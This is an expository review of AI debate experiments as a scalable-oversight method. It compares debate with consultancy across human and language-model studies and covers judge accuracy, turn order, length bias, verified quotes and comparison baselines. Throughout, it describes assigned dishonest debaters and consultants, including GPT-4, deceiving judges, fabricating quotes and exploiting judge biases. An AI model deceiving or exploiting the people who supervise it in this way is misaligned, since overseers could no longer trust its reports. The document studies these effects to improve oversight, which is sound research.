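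In the debate, the dishonest debater used the same quotation about disturbances. After the opening statements, the judge leaned towards the wrong answer, partly because they had overlooked a mention of weapons in the honest debater's evidence. The honest debater pointed out the mistake and then, in the third round, quoted the line about the invoice. The judge finished with 99% confidence in the correct answer. Under the scoring rule, the debate judge scored −0.11 and the consultancy judge −1.82.

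A persistent judge can sometimes get the truth out of a dishonest consultant. In a consultancy about *Muck Man*, the consultant argued that the main benefit of becoming a "changeling", a human altered to live on another planet, was superhuman powers. The judge noticed gaps between the quotations and asked the consultant to fill them in. The consultant supplied the words on both sides of one gap but left out the middle. When the judge insisted, the missing words turned out to be "hardly anyone wanted to become a changeling", and the judge finished by assigning 90% to the correct answer. The team describes this outcome as atypical.

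### Accuracy, and what a round was worth

The team collected 413 debates and consultancies. GPT-4 replaced the human experts in about two fifths of them, but the judges were always human.

| Experts | Format | Number | Judge accuracy | Mean rounds | New quoted characters per round | Bits per round | Mean judge score | Calibration error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People | Debate | 154 | 84% | 2.7 | 362 | 0.09 | −0.89 | 0.11 |
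| People | Consultancy | 96 | 74% | 4.0 | 402 | 0.01 | −1.24 | 0.17 |
| GPT-4 | Debate | 87 | 78% | 3.8 | 127 | 0.00 | −1.20 | 0.16 |
| GPT-4 | Consultancy | 76 | 80% | 4.2 | 169 | 0.01 | −1.16 | 0.17 |

The difference in judge accuracy between human debate and human consultancy is statistically significant (*p* = 0.04). After each debate, the debaters rated whether the official answer was correct. Their ratings suggest a practical ceiling on judge accuracy of about 92.5%, which is 8.5 points above the result for human debate. Debates were shorter than consultancies and revealed less of the story (3.5% on average, compared with 5.8%).

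Bits per round is the change in log₂ of the judge's credence in the correct answer from the start of the session to the end, divided by the number of rounds. Human debates averaged 0.09 bits per round, more than the 0.05 penalty for continuing. The other three settings averaged almost zero.

Very confident mistakes explain this result, even though judges in those settings started close to 50% and ended up right 74 to 80% of the time. A judge who goes from 50% to 99% for the correct answer gains almost 1 bit, while one who goes from 50% to 99% for the wrong answer loses 5.6 bits. It takes nearly six such gains to offset one such loss. A judge who always claimed to be 99% sure and was right 80% of the time would average a score of −1.34 before any penalties.

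A judge who gave each answer 50% and stopped immediately would score −1. The average judge scored lower than that in both GPT-4 settings and in human consultancy. In human debate, the average judge scored only 0.11 bits above −1, which is much less impressive than 84% accuracy suggests.

The calibration error in the last column is the average gap between judges' stated confidence and their accuracy, with final verdicts grouped into ten-point confidence bands. Judges were best calibrated in human debates, but even there they were right only 88% of the time when they were at least 95% confident. Supervisors are unlikely to double-check such confident verdicts, so this overconfidence is a worse problem for them than the overall error rate.

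The team also plotted calibration using the credences from every turn. Judges in all four settings were overconfident when they reported credences above 90%. Below that, they were underconfident in human debates and overconfident in human consultancies. These curves are harder to trust than the final verdicts because no score depended on the earlier credences. The paper argues that judges had no reason to misreport their beliefs to the debaters, but a judge who leaned towards one answer could have reported 50% to keep both debaters trying to persuade them.

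### Why GPT-4 gave a different pattern

With GPT-4, debate and consultancy showed no detectable difference. GPT-4 received the full story, instructions and two example transcripts with their stories, but it used its evidence poorly. In its debates, 35% of the quoted material repeated earlier quotations, compared with 3% in debates between people. Judges also rated how well debaters engaged with their opponent's arguments on a scale from 1 to 5, giving GPT-4 an average of 1.6 and people 2.5.

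GPT-4 was also worse than human consultants at deceiving judges. Dishonest human consultants deceived the judge 40% of the time. A consultant who revealed nothing might hope to succeed half the time, but the judge would find the silence suspicious because an honest expert would have no reason to be so unhelpful. Judges who questioned GPT-4 were right 87% of the time when it defended the wrong answer and only 74% when it defended the right one. They learned to ask it to summarize the whole story or make the case for the other answer, and its replies often revealed that it was lying. When GPT-4 was honest, these questions exposed no lie, but judges remained suspicious.

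Michael and colleagues see a trend in these results. Replacing GPT-4 with more skilled human experts raised accuracy in debate from 78% to 84% and lowered it in consultancy from 80% to 74%. If the trend continued with still better experts, it would be a strong argument for debate, because a supervision method should improve as the systems it supervises improve. But neither change is statistically significant, and GPT-4 may have been a poor liar because it was trained to be helpful and honest, rather than because it was less skilled. The comparison therefore justifies repeating the experiment with better models, but it is only weak evidence of what the results would be.

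### Judges who stopped too early

The team read every human debate and consultancy in which the judge was wrong and tagged the causes. The percentages imply 24 mistaken debates and 25 mistaken consultancies. One mistake could have several causes, and these were the main ones:

| Cause | Mistaken debates | Mistaken consultancies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The honest expert left out important evidence | 46% | 20% |
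| The judge missed a clear argument for the right answer | 38% | 20% |
| The dishonest expert played to a false intuition | 29% | 24% |
| The judge stopped after one round | 25% | 8% |
| A debater didn't respond to the other's case | 21% | 0% |
| The judge misread the question | 17% | 4% |
| The question itself was faulty | 13% | 4% |
| The judge stopped right after changing sides | 8% | 4% |
| The judge couldn't get the key evidence from a dishonest consultant | not applicable | 52% |

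A third of the debates that the judge got wrong ended either after the openings or just after the judge had changed sides. In both cases the losing debater had no chance to answer the reasoning behind the verdict. A debate that ends after the openings is much like the pairs of unanswered arguments in the single-turn study.

One of these debates was about *The Avenger*, in which a man named Robert kills a scientist named Peter. The question was what the reader finally understands about the opening scene. The honest debater argued that Robert is conflicted, and quoted a description of a tear running down his cheek. The dishonest debater argued that Robert has completely embraced cold logic, and quoted a speech in which he calls himself "a being of logic". The judge gave the dishonest debater's answer a 70% probability and ended the debate, writing that there was "likely to be no follow up".

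The obvious reply was that, by the dishonest debater's own account, the speech belongs to a flashback and comes before the killing, so Robert still shed a tear after making it. The judge's mistake was to stop at 70%, where the expected loss was 0.88 bits, when the penalty for hearing this reply was 0.05 bits. The paper calls the verdict highly confident and miscalibrated, which is a little unfair, because a judge who says 70% should be wrong three times in ten.

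The team suggests making judges wait one more round after the openings and after any change of sides, or giving them a stronger incentive to be right. It also suspects its penalty was effectively larger than 0.05, because it had ignored the time and effort another round takes.

The first remedy takes little effort and is probably worth trying, but the evidence for it is incomplete. The team tagged only mistakes and did not publish how often judges stopped after one round and were right. If they often did so on easy questions, stopping early may have caused less harm than the table suggests. The average of 0.09 bits per round doesn't show that later rounds were worth holding, because it includes the opening statements, which may have been the most informative part of the debate.

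In the largest category of errors, the honest debater failed to use available evidence, which makes the team optimistic that better debaters would make judges more accurate. But better debaters would also lie better, and an error analysis will tend to find more room for improvement on the honest side. A missed quotation is easy to find afterwards in the story, whereas to find a missed lie, someone has to invent it and guess whether the judge would have believed it.

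The obfuscated arguments that the OpenAI team encountered were not a significant problem in these debates, and the researchers tagged only one of the debates that judges got wrong as confusing. The questions may explain this more than the rules do, because a claim about a short story usually depends on a few quotable passages, while the OpenAI team's physics arguments had dozens of steps and no text to check them against.

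### What happened to exposed lies

Michael and colleagues dropped the rule that judges should vote against any debater caught lying, partly to see which norms would develop without it. Judges still came to vote heavily against debaters they caught in an obvious lie.

This is usually sensible, because the dishonest debater has more reason to lie. It fails when the honest debater misreads the story, or when a dishonest debater persuades the judge that a true statement was a lie. It also failed at least once because an honest debater deliberately lied.

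That debate was about *Stalemate in Space*, in which a woman named Evelyn infiltrates an enemy's household. The correct answer was that the enemy, Perat, trusts her because she has fooled him, and the wrong one was that he reads her true thoughts and manipulates her. The dishonest debater pointed out that Evelyn shoots her own father in front of Perat, which suggests manipulation. The honest debater falsely replied that another woman had fired the shot. The judge asked for proof, the honest debater couldn't produce any, and the judge ended at 99% for the wrong answer. The lie lost the debate even though it was about a side issue and other evidence supported the correct answer.

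A strict rule against lying would have produced the same verdict. In the original proposal this is acceptable, because debaters trained under the rule would learn not to lie. While debaters are still learning, the rule is only a clue about who is honest, and its value depends on how often honest debaters lie or make mistakes. The team expects the rule to become more useful as debaters improve.

Unanswered claims raise a similar question. If both debaters are excellent, the judge can treat a failure to refute a claim as proof that it is true, but an ordinary debater may only have run out of space. As a safer fallback, the team has judges decide only when one side has positively proved its case and otherwise report low confidence, though this gives up much of the power of the original idea.

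Asking judges to guess what the question's writer had in mind can also reward them for predicting the writer's mistakes rather than finding the truth about a story. A question about *Rx* asks for the specialties of the Red and Green Doctors, who practise medicine and surgery in the story, but neither answer option says so. One debater admitted this straight away and argued about which mistake the writer was more likely to have made. The judge chose "unknown" at 60%, which matched the official answer.

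### How solid the ten-point difference is

The published figures correspond to 130 correct verdicts in 154 debates and 71 in 96 consultancies. The *p*-value of 0.04 is fragile, because one more incorrect verdict in the debates would have raised it to about 0.06. The data are compatible with an advantage for debate of anywhere from roughly zero to 21 percentage points.

The calculation also assumes that the verdicts are independent, which they weren't, because the same 19 people debated and judged repeatedly and some stories and questions came up several times. To check whether this mattered, the team compared how much the verdicts varied within a story or question with how much they varied overall. If some stories were much easier than others, verdicts on the same story should have varied less, but they mostly didn't. With fewer than two sessions per question on average, however, this check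 could easily miss a real effect.

The researchers also fitted a logistic model that allows judges' skill to vary, both overall and by format. It puts an average judge's accuracy at about 86% in human debate and 75% in human consultancy (*p* = 0.0487). So the difference probably doesn't come from better judges happening to judge more debates. The model doesn't account for differences between debaters or changes in a judge over time.

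Timing is a more serious concern. The team collected data from February to August 2023 but introduced consultancy only in June and GPT-4 in July. By then, some participants had left and others had joined. Those who stayed had months of practice at judging debates but were new to consultancy. The team held feedback sessions to discuss mistakes and share tactics, mostly for the newer formats, which may have helped to close the gap. Randomly assigning each question to a format from the start would have avoided the problem.

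Six of the paper's authors also debated and judged. Participants couldn't see who else was in a session until it was over, but they always knew whether they were in a debate or a consultancy, and the researchers among them knew which result they hoped for. Even without cheating, a researcher could have skewed the comparison by trying slightly harder in one format than in the other.

These problems don't show that the effect is spurious. The effect also has a plausible mechanism, since a debate opponent can quote what a dishonest consultant would leave out. A reader could reasonably believe that debate beat consultancy here but doubt that the true advantage is close to ten points.

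### How this fits with the failures of 2022

In two 2022 studies, the same group had found that arguments did not help. All three studies used the same source of questions but differed in almost everything else.

| | Single-turn, 2022 | Two-turn, 2022 | Live debate, 2023 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What the judge saw of the story | All of it | All of it | Only the quotations |
| Time limit | 90 seconds, plus 30 to choose | 5 minutes per verdict | None |
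| Arguments | One per side | One per side, then a counter-argument to each | As many rounds as the judge wanted, 2.7 on average |
| Could the judge ask questions? | No | No | Yes |
| Verdict | One of two answers | A slider, with the option to abstain | A probability |
| Judges | 194 crowdworkers | 16 selected freelancers | The 19 participants |
| What the judge had in the comparison condition | The story and both sides' snippets | The story and both sides' snippets | One consultant, honest half the time |
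| Result | No benefit from the arguments | No benefit from the arguments | 84% with debate, 74% without |

The differences in the last two rows explain most of the apparent conflict. Parrish and colleagues asked whether arguments help someone who already has the story and the best quotations from both sides, while Michael and colleagues asked whether a second expert helps someone who has neither. The answer can easily be no to one question and yes to the other. The 2022 experiments had no condition in which judges saw only one side's evidence, and those in 2023 didn't test judges who had both sides' quotations but no arguments.

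Arguments could also help judges much more in 2023 than in Parrish and colleagues' two-turn study, where they could have added only about ten points. The 2023 judges did not have the story, so they could hardly guess the answer and relied on the debate for nearly everything they knew. In 91% of debates, their opening credence was between 45% and 55%.

Quotations had helped judges in the single-turn study when commentary did not, and they may have been most of what helped them in 2023 too. The most common cause of mistakes in consultancy was missing evidence, which a second set of quotations would help to supply even if the two experts never answered each other. Consultants quoted more than debaters did, so the amount of quotation can't explain debate's advantage. Debate added a second person, who chose quotations to support the other answer.

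Michael and colleagues give more credit to the exchange itself. In their debates, unlike those of 2022, only the judge decided when to stop, so any claim might face a reply. Judges could also ask about whatever confused them. In the debate about Pashkov, the honest debater quoted the planted invoice only after the judge asked how Pashkov had framed the Cubans, so both the quotation and the questioning mattered.

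These explanations are hard to separate because the team changed the judge's access to the story, the length of the debate, the questioning and the comparison condition all at once. The questions debated also differed, so the 84% can't be compared directly with the 2022 accuracies. One way to isolate the effect of the exchange between the debaters is to give the judge two opposing experts who never see each other's text. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* later used this baseline and called it double consultancy.

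## Language models as debaters: turn order, number of rounds, length and quotation

Michael and colleagues found no advantage for debate over consultancy when GPT-4 argued. A few months later, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, found a clear benefit from debates between language models on the same kind of question. They relied on detailed prompts, an automatic check of quotations and a procedure for picking the most persuasive of several drafts, and did not train the debaters.

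Models give researchers more control than human writers do. Two copies of one model are equally skilled, and they can argue hundreds of questions in a day. But models brought new problems. As debaters, they made up quotations, and they conceded when they had to defend the wrong answer. As judges, they favoured longer arguments and were swayed by the order of the answers.

### Two copies of one model

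Like Michael and colleagues, Khan and colleagues used hard QuALITY questions and let only the debaters read the story. Each debate had three rounds of simultaneous turns.

Both debaters received the same prompt apart from the answer they had to defend. It listed what the judge would reward, such as verified quotes and convincing counter-arguments, and it gave different advice for each round:

1. Give the judge the context needed to understand your answer, and make your case.
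2. List the biggest flaws in your opponent's argument and attack them.
3. List your opponent's criticisms of your argument and answer them.

Without advice on when to attack and when to defend, model debaters often repeated themselves or added to their own case instead of attacking their opponent's. Human debaters had mostly worked this out for themselves.

Khan and colleagues also tried giving the dishonest debater its own prompt, with tips on how to deceive. Judges became more accurate, but usually because the debater had admitted that it was defending the wrong answer. If a dishonest debater always confesses, judges are always right, but the method is useless when nobody knows which answer is wrong. They therefore chose prompts by how often a debater won when it argued both sides, not by judge accuracy. Even rewording a small part of the consultant's prompt led to concessions on another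 3% of questions.

The main experiment used best-of-*N* sampling with *N* = 16, so the debater wrote 16 drafts of each turn. A second model, which couldn't see the story, judged each draft against a dummy opponent who said only "My answer is the best choice, and my opponent is wrong." Each draft's rating was the probability this model gave to its answer, and the highest-rated draft went into the debate. In one published example, one draft scored 99.98% and another 95.4%.

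### What the 76% should be compared with

The main model judge was GPT-4-Turbo, a model from late 2023. The human judges were 21 annotators, whom the researchers chose from 30 recruits by how well they agreed with one another and how well they explained their verdicts. They made 953 judgments on 47 questions. This table gives judge accuracy:

| What the judge had | GPT-4-Turbo as judge | Human judges |
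| --- | --- | --- |
| Only the question and the two answers | 48% | 60% |
| A consultant, honest half the time | 54% | 78% |
| A debate | 76% | 88% |
| The whole story | 92.5% | at least 89% (estimate) |

The last human figure is Pang and colleagues' result for hard questions. Khan and colleagues expected people who could read the story to do at least as well on their questions, because they kept only those that every unhurried annotator had answered correctly.

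Quanta Magazine's *Debate May Help AI Models Converge on Truth* describes the 54% consultancy score as the result of "debate-free tests", which wrongly suggests that the judge had no help. In consultancy, the judge read three rounds of argument from one expert, and a judge who always believed the consultant would have scored 50%. The judge scored 48% with no arguments and 76% with debate, so debate was 22 percentage points better than consultancy and 28 points better than no arguments. The article also says that the models were trained to be persuasive, but the researchers only selected among the models' drafts.

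Debate's advantage over consultancy was statistically significant for human judges, both when they read a finished transcript (*p* = 0.001) and when they could ask questions (*p* = 0.048).

Khan and colleagues' first trial with human judges, in November 2023, used GPT-4 without selecting among drafts, and debate already did better than consultancy. Across all their trials with GPT-4 models, people judged finished debates correctly 86 to 92% of the time. The prompts are therefore a more likely explanation than draft selection for the difference from Michael and colleagues' result. Michael and colleagues' GPT-4 debaters had often repeated quotes, and Khan and colleagues' prompt told debaters that this had no advantage. However, the questions and judges also differed, and nobody has separated these causes.

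Selection seemed to help model judges. Khan and colleagues compared 20 debaters, built from four models with different amounts of selection and revision. Debaters that won more often against others also led the judge to more accurate answers when they argued against copies of themselves. Consultants showed the opposite pattern, because selection helped dishonest ones more than honest ones. The researchers call the debate result "weak evidence" that perfect play would produce the truth. Much of the variation came from differences between the four models, and a more capable model is probably better at finding evidence as well as at persuading.

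In 67% of the debates that people judged wrongly, the honest debater had chosen its evidence poorly, often leaving out a quote that would have settled the question.

### A small replication and an earlier one-turn version

In *Replicating Increased Truthfulness with AI Debate*, Fleming ran the original code on 40 questions, with GPT-4 Turbo in every role and without selecting among drafts. The replication took about four hours and cost around $60.

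| What the judge had | Correct out of 40 | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Only the question and the two answers | 16 | 40% |
| A dishonest consultant | 13 | 32.5% |
| An honest consultant | 39 | 97.5% |
| A debate | 33 | 82.5% |
| A debate with questions from the judge | 30 | 75% |
| The whole story | 34 | 85% |

Fleming gives average accuracy in consultancy as 57.5%, but the two consultancy rows average 65%. Debate is still more accurate. With 40 questions, the standard error of the debate figure is about 6 points, so the replication supports a large gain over no arguments but can't show whether debate is as good as reading the story. Because it used the same code, questions and model family as the original, it is good evidence that the result is reproducible but provides little evidence about whether other models or tasks would give the same result.

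Anthropic had tried a simpler protocol earlier, described in Radhakrishnan (2023), *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*. Each debater wrote a single opening statement that tried to anticipate the obvious objections, and neither saw the other's text. Radhakrishnan chose this format because models in previous attempts at the company had failed to engage with their opponents and lost coherence over several rounds.

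On 500 held-out QuALITY questions, a judge based on Claude 2 was right 73.1% of the time with these statements, while a similar judge without them was right 67.2% of the time. After the debater and judge were trained, the figures were 77.7% and 67.0%. Even before training, two arguments that didn't answer each other raised the judge's accuracy by about 6 points. In Parrish and colleagues' single-turn study, such arguments had not helped people who could look at the story. Unanswered arguments may be useful mainly to a judge who can't see the story, though the two studies also used different writers and judges.

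### Writing at the same time or in turn

The 2018 digit game favoured whoever moved second. In a sequential debate, the second speaker also has the last word. Zachary Kenton, who co-led a 2024 debate study at Google DeepMind, told Quanta Magazine that language models are "susceptible to inconsequential features such as which debater had the last word". Khan and colleagues avoided this problem by using simultaneous rounds throughout, so their results can't show how much speaking order matters.

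Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, ran both sequential and simultaneous debates. Four models, including OpenAI's o3 and Claude Sonnet 4, debated 145 moral dilemmas and matters of opinion, with Claude 3.5 Haiku as the judge. Each debater had three turns of about 200 words. In sequential debates, the judge significantly favoured the second speaker in five of the six pairings of models, the exception being o3 against Gemini 2.0 Flash. Each pairing had 290 debates, so a significant result required roughly 163 wins, or 56%. The experiment could not measure the judge's accuracy because the questions had no correct answers.

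The study's design doesn't rule out that some or all of the second speaker's advantage came from having the easier side. In sequential debates, the first speaker chose a side after reading a description of the judge, which the researchers had written to clash with that model's own views. Models tended to choose the side such a judge would prefer, so first speakers often argued against their own views, which made models less persuasive in this study. Second speakers got the remaining side. The actual judge never received the description and was instructed to stay objective. It also tended to pick the same side of a dilemma no matter who defended it, with about 86% agreement across the sequential debates on a question.

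The newest evidence on order, from human judges, points the other way. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), people chose the correct side 63% of the time when it spoke first and 41% of the time when it spoke second, across 369 judgments. In most of these debates, the experimenters had built a cognitive bias into one side's case. In the 72 judgments without that manipulation, the gap was wider, at 75% and 32%.

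If each side spoke first equally often, these judges chose the first speaker about 61% of the time overall and about 71% of the time without the manipulation. Their average accuracy was only 52% and 54%, so speaking order affected their verdicts much more than which side was right. Because a model and a group of people can have different biases, a rule designed to compensate for one judge's bias could make another's worse.

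*When Order Matters* (2026) also finds an advantage for speaking first, in discussions where several models settle on a majority answer. When a strong model spoke before two weaker ones, it had more influence and the group was more accurate. These discussions have no separate judge, and the first speaker influences the other participants directly, so this is at best indirect evidence about debate.

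Simultaneous turns have become a common default. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) uses them and cites Carro and colleagues' finding as the reason. The choice is sensible even if that finding is wrong, because simultaneous turns give both debaters the same information. They don't remove order entirely, since the judge still has to read one argument first.

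### More rounds and questions from the judge

In January 2024, Khan and colleagues varied the number of debate rounds from one to six, with GPT-4-Turbo debaters and several model judges. The judges were most accurate after one or two rounds. As a judge, GPT-3.5-Turbo became significantly less accurate after the second round, while GPT-4-Turbo stayed about the same. In consultancy, judge accuracy improved with more rounds, perhaps because the extra questions made the judge less inclined to agree with the consultant.

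They used three rounds anyway. A debater needed at least three to make a case, attack the opponent's and defend its own, and three rounds gave human judges two chances to ask questions. The fixed number also prevented judges from stopping too early, as Michael and colleagues' judges had sometimes done. These are reasonable grounds, but none is evidence that three rounds make verdicts more accurate.

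The researchers suspected that the extra rounds didn't help because dishonest debaters became more persuasive as a debate went on. But the model that rated the drafts scored dishonest ones as less convincing in later rounds and honest ones as more convincing. The conflict may arise because the model compared each draft with the dummy opponent's empty reply instead of the real one. An honest argument can look better against an empty reply without becoming more convincing against a real one.

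In the 2024 study of trained debaters mentioned earlier, judge accuracy did not differ between one and two turns. Most later studies have kept to three turns, and both Carro and colleagues and *Humans Correct Their Judgments* gave each debater that many. Khan and colleagues never varied the number of rounds for human judges, but they did survey 16 of them. Of those, 44% said that more than three rounds would be useful, and none said they usually decided after the first.

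Letting the judge ask questions made no difference to human judges' accuracy and lowered model judges' accuracy. Fleming's smaller experiment also had fewer correct verdicts when the judge could ask questions (30, compared with 33), but a difference that small could easily be chance.

This is surprising because in the 2023 debates between people, a judge's question sometimes brought out the decisive quotation. Those judges could prolong a debate until they had an answer, whereas Khan and colleagues' judges had to decide after three rounds. The debaters were also language models instead of people, and a question helps less if the honest debater can't find the right passage to answer it. No experiment has varied the judge's control over the number of rounds separately from the type of debater.

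### Length limits

Khan and colleagues tested the effect of length in a tournament between Claude 2.1 and GPT-4-Turbo, each writing arguments of about 100, 200 or 300 words. With GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, debaters won more often when they wrote more. This made other comparisons unreliable, because a new prompt or an extra round of revision could appear to improve a debater just by making its arguments longer.

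The researchers asked debaters for 100 words per turn, but Claude sometimes overshot by 70 words. They therefore generated three times as many drafts as they needed and discarded any outside the range of 70 to 150 words. If too few were left, they truncated longer ones. Consultants could write up to 300 words per turn, so that the judge read at most 900 words from the experts in both debate and consultancy. Otherwise, debate might have outperformed consultancy just because the judge had more to read.

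The tournament measured which debater won, so it shows that length limits should be equal but doesn't show how long arguments should be. The researchers tried arguments of 80 to 110 words and of 300 to 350 words with human judges. In the survey, 56% of judges said longer arguments made debates easier to judge, and 38% said length made no difference.

Model judges have since become less sensitive to length. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) added harmless padding to answers and had models pick the better of two responses. The measured bias towards the padded answer was 0.547 for Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, and about 0.13 for the larger MiniMax models. The judges compared ordinary answers, not debates, but a bias of 0.13 is still large enough to affect a comparison between two closely matched debaters.

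Newer studies set their exact length limits mostly for convenience. *Humans Correct Their Judgments* limits each turn to 100 words to hold people's attention. Carro and colleagues chose about 200 words, and their prompt repeats almost word for word Khan and colleagues' rule of thumb about paragraph length and ban on concluding paragraphs.

### Verified quotes

A judge who can't see the story can't tell a real quotation from an invented one. In Khan and colleagues' debates, a program searched the story for each quote, ignoring punctuation and capital letters, and labelled it verified if it found an exact match and unverified if it didn't. The check doesn't detect quotes that are misleading or out of context, and it gives a quote with one miscopied word the same label as a wholly invented sentence.

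Labels that mark quotes as verified or unverified help only if the judge uses them. The researchers tested this on 150 questions by changing the labels in finished debates. With their first prompt, the judge, GPT-4-Turbo, was equally accurate whether they marked a debater's quotes as verified or unverified, so it was ignoring the labels. They then explained the labelling system more explicitly and told the judge to consider whether it could trust each argument. After that, accuracy was high when they marked the dishonest debater's quotes as unverified and low when they marked the honest debater's quotes that way.

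The second result shows that the judge had learned to distrust unverified quotes. It also means an honest debater can lose by quoting carelessly.

Khan and colleagues also compared debates containing only quotes, only arguments, or both. GPT-4-Turbo was most accurate with only quotes and least accurate with only arguments, and the order was the same in consultancy. Adding a debater's own words to the quotes helped the dishonest side more than the honest one. Parrish and colleagues' single-turn study had suggested the same for human judges.

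This is awkward for debate, which is supposed to work because arguments expose lies. On these questions, a judge would have done better with only the two opposing sets of quotations. The researchers kept the arguments because they are easier for people to read and closer to how people would use such a system. Many questions also have no text to quote from, so the judge would have to rely on the arguments alone.

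Radhakrishnan used a similar check in 2023 but set no limit on how much a debater could quote. A debater could in principle have quoted the whole story, which would have removed the judge's disadvantage. But the amount of quotation stayed roughly constant during training, so he didn't add one.

The comparison of quotes with arguments dates from January 2024. Carro and colleagues tested newer models, but their dilemmas had no source text to quote, so we can't tell from their experiments whether the result still holds. Better debaters might add more to their evidence than GPT-4-Turbo did, or they might be better at explaining evidence away.

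### Swapping the answers

Model judges often changed their verdict when answers A and B swapped places, along with their arguments. To compensate, Khan and colleagues had model judges read every finished debate in both orders and averaged the results. The arguments therefore could not mention a letter or a debater's name, which would no longer have matched after the swap. People do use names and letters in interactive debates, so the researchers had to run those debates twice.

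Experimenters can swap the order of the two debaters' texts only when the turns are simultaneous. In a sequential debate, the second speaker responds to the first, so after a swap the judge would read the reply before the text it answers. Carro and colleagues could only change which model opened the debate and run it again.

Averaging prevents the bias from favouring one debater, but it doesn't correct the verdicts. Suppose a share *f* of debates get a different verdict after the swap. In each of those, one of the two verdicts is right and the other is wrong, so average accuracy can't be higher than

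1 − *f*/2

In Yang and colleagues' test, changing the order changed the smallest Qwen3 model's verdict in 32% of cases, which limits its accuracy to 84% however good the debaters are. The verdicts of MiniMax-M2.7, a much better judge, changed in 14.7% of cases, which limits its accuracy to about 92.7%.

A judge's confidence doesn't reliably indicate whether swapping the answers would change its verdict. GPT-4-Turbo was usually less confident when a swap changed its verdict, but its confidence was still above 98% in about a quarter of cases. A swap changes both an answer's letter and its place in the transcript, so it can't show which of them affected the verdict.

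### Thinking before writing

Khan and colleagues gave each debater a scratchpad, hidden from the opponent and the judge, where it planned its argument and listed possible quotes before writing. They tested four versions of the debater prompt on 291 questions, adding one feature at a time. Both Claude 2.1 and GPT-4-Turbo won noticeably more often with the scratchpad, and it was the most useful addition for GPT-4-Turbo. Having the model restate which answer it was defending helped Claude, mainly by reducing concessions. A description of the judging criteria helped Claude a little but did not help GPT-4-Turbo.

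These gains are in persuasiveness, and the researchers did not report how the scratchpad alone affected judge accuracy. They also aren't direct evidence about current models, many of which reason before answering without being asked. One such model, o3, won more than 70% of its simultaneous debates in Carro and colleagues' study, but it differs from the other debaters in many ways, so we can't tell how much the reasoning contributed.

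### How to read a verdict from a model

The simpler of two common ways to get a verdict from a model judge is to have it write out its reasoning and finish with "Answer: A" or "Answer: B", which a program then finds. Khan and colleagues used this method for their verdicts. It lets the judge reason before answering, but it gives no measure of confidence, and it fails if the judge refuses to choose or uses a different format.

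The other way is to look at the probabilities the model assigns to "A" and "B" as its next word. If their logarithms are *a* and *b*, the judge's credence in answer A is

*p* = *e*^*a* / (*e*^*a* + *e*^*b*)

This method always produces a number, even when the judge is nearly undecided. Radhakrishnan used the difference *a* − *b* to reward debaters during training, and Khan and colleagues used probabilities to rate drafts and estimate the judge's confidence. But the number is less reliable when the model is poorly calibrated, and GPT-4-Turbo was consistently overconfident. The method doesn't work at all with some models. GPT-4-Base, which wasn't trained to follow instructions, chose A every time.

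A program that reads verdicts from text needs a rule for replies it can't interpret, and that rule can distort the results. Yang and colleagues had this problem in an experiment published in July 2026. Two models judged which of two responses was better, then exchanged up to three rounds of rebuttals, with no separate judge. When Qwen3-1.7B debated with a much stronger model, GLM-5.1, accuracy rose by 31.7 percentage points between the first verdict and the last. Pairs from the same family, and pairs of top models, gained between 0.5 and 5 points.

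The program recorded the verdicts but not the models' replies or whether it could read them. When it couldn't read a verdict, it entered A in the first round and kept the previous verdict in later rounds. A large improvement could therefore mean that the models had persuaded each other, or only that the program could read more of their replies.

Suppose a model is right 90% of the time, but the program can't read 40% of its first-round verdicts, and A is the right answer half the time. The recorded accuracy in the first round would be

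0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 50% = 74%

If the program can read every verdict in the next round, accuracy rises by 16 points without the model changing its mind about anything.

Yang and colleagues can't tell how often this happened without running the experiment again, so they don't treat the gains as evidence that debate works. Even if every reply had been readable, the gains may just reflect the weaker model adopting the stronger one's answer, since GLM-5.1 and Qwen3-4B reached 89.7% together, while GLM-5.1 scored 90.0% alone. Yang and colleagues recommend saving every raw reply, every intermediate verdict and a note of whether the program could read it. This takes very little effort and would have shown how often the problem occurred.

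## What debate is compared with, and how the judge is kept less informed

A judge's accuracy with a debate needs to be compared with its accuracy without one. Khan and colleagues' model judge did far better with a debate than with no arguments, but about 16 percentage points worse than with the whole story. Debate therefore looks useful to a supervisor who has no other help, but a supervisor who could give the judge the whole story would do better to do that instead.

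### What each comparison isolates

Most experiments use one or more of five comparisons.

| Comparison | What the judge has | What subtracting it from debate accuracy measures |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Naive judge | The question and the answers | Whether the debate helps the judge at all |
| Consultancy | One expert, assigned the wrong answer half the time | The effect of adding an opponent, including the opponent's evidence |
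| Double consultancy | Two experts for opposite answers, neither of whom sees the other's text | The effect of letting the experts answer each other |
| Open consultancy | One expert, who chooses which answer to defend | The effect of an opponent when nobody makes the expert lie |
| Full access | Everything the debaters can see | How much the judge loses by relying on the debaters |

Debate adds several features to consultancy at once, and double consultancy helps to separate their effects. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, judges were right 68% of the time with one consultant. Accuracy was 72% in ensembled consultancy, where the judge assesses two opposing consultants separately and the researchers combine the assessments. It was 75% in double consultancy, where the judge reads both consultants together.

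To see why combining helps, suppose a judge ends up 90% sure of the right answer after hearing the case for it, and 60% sure of the wrong answer after hearing the case for that one. In ordinary consultancy, this judge would believe either expert and be right half the time. Comparing the two confidence levels picks the right answer, even though neither expert has answered the other. The researchers concluded that hearing both sides' information matters more to accuracy than refutation does. That fits the earlier suspicion that a second set of quotations accounted for much of the benefit in Michael and colleagues' debates.

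### An invented example

Take some two-answer maths problems that the judge can read in full. All the numbers here are made up.

| Condition | Judge accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| Naive judge | 75% |
| Consultant defends the right answer | 95% |
| Consultant defends the wrong answer | 35% |
| Consultancy, average of the two | 65% |
| Debate | 74% |

The judge's accuracy is 9 points higher with debate than with consultancy, but 1 point lower than that of the naive judge, who answers without experts. The dishonest consultant persuades the judge to abandon many answers that the judge would have got right alone, and debate avoids most, but not all, of that loss. If a paper reported only the comparison with consultancy, debate could look like a success even though the judge would have done slightly better with no experts.

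Now let the consultant choose a side, and suppose it chooses the right answer 85% of the time. If the judge reacts to it as before, accuracy is

0.85 × 95% + 0.15 × 35% = 86%
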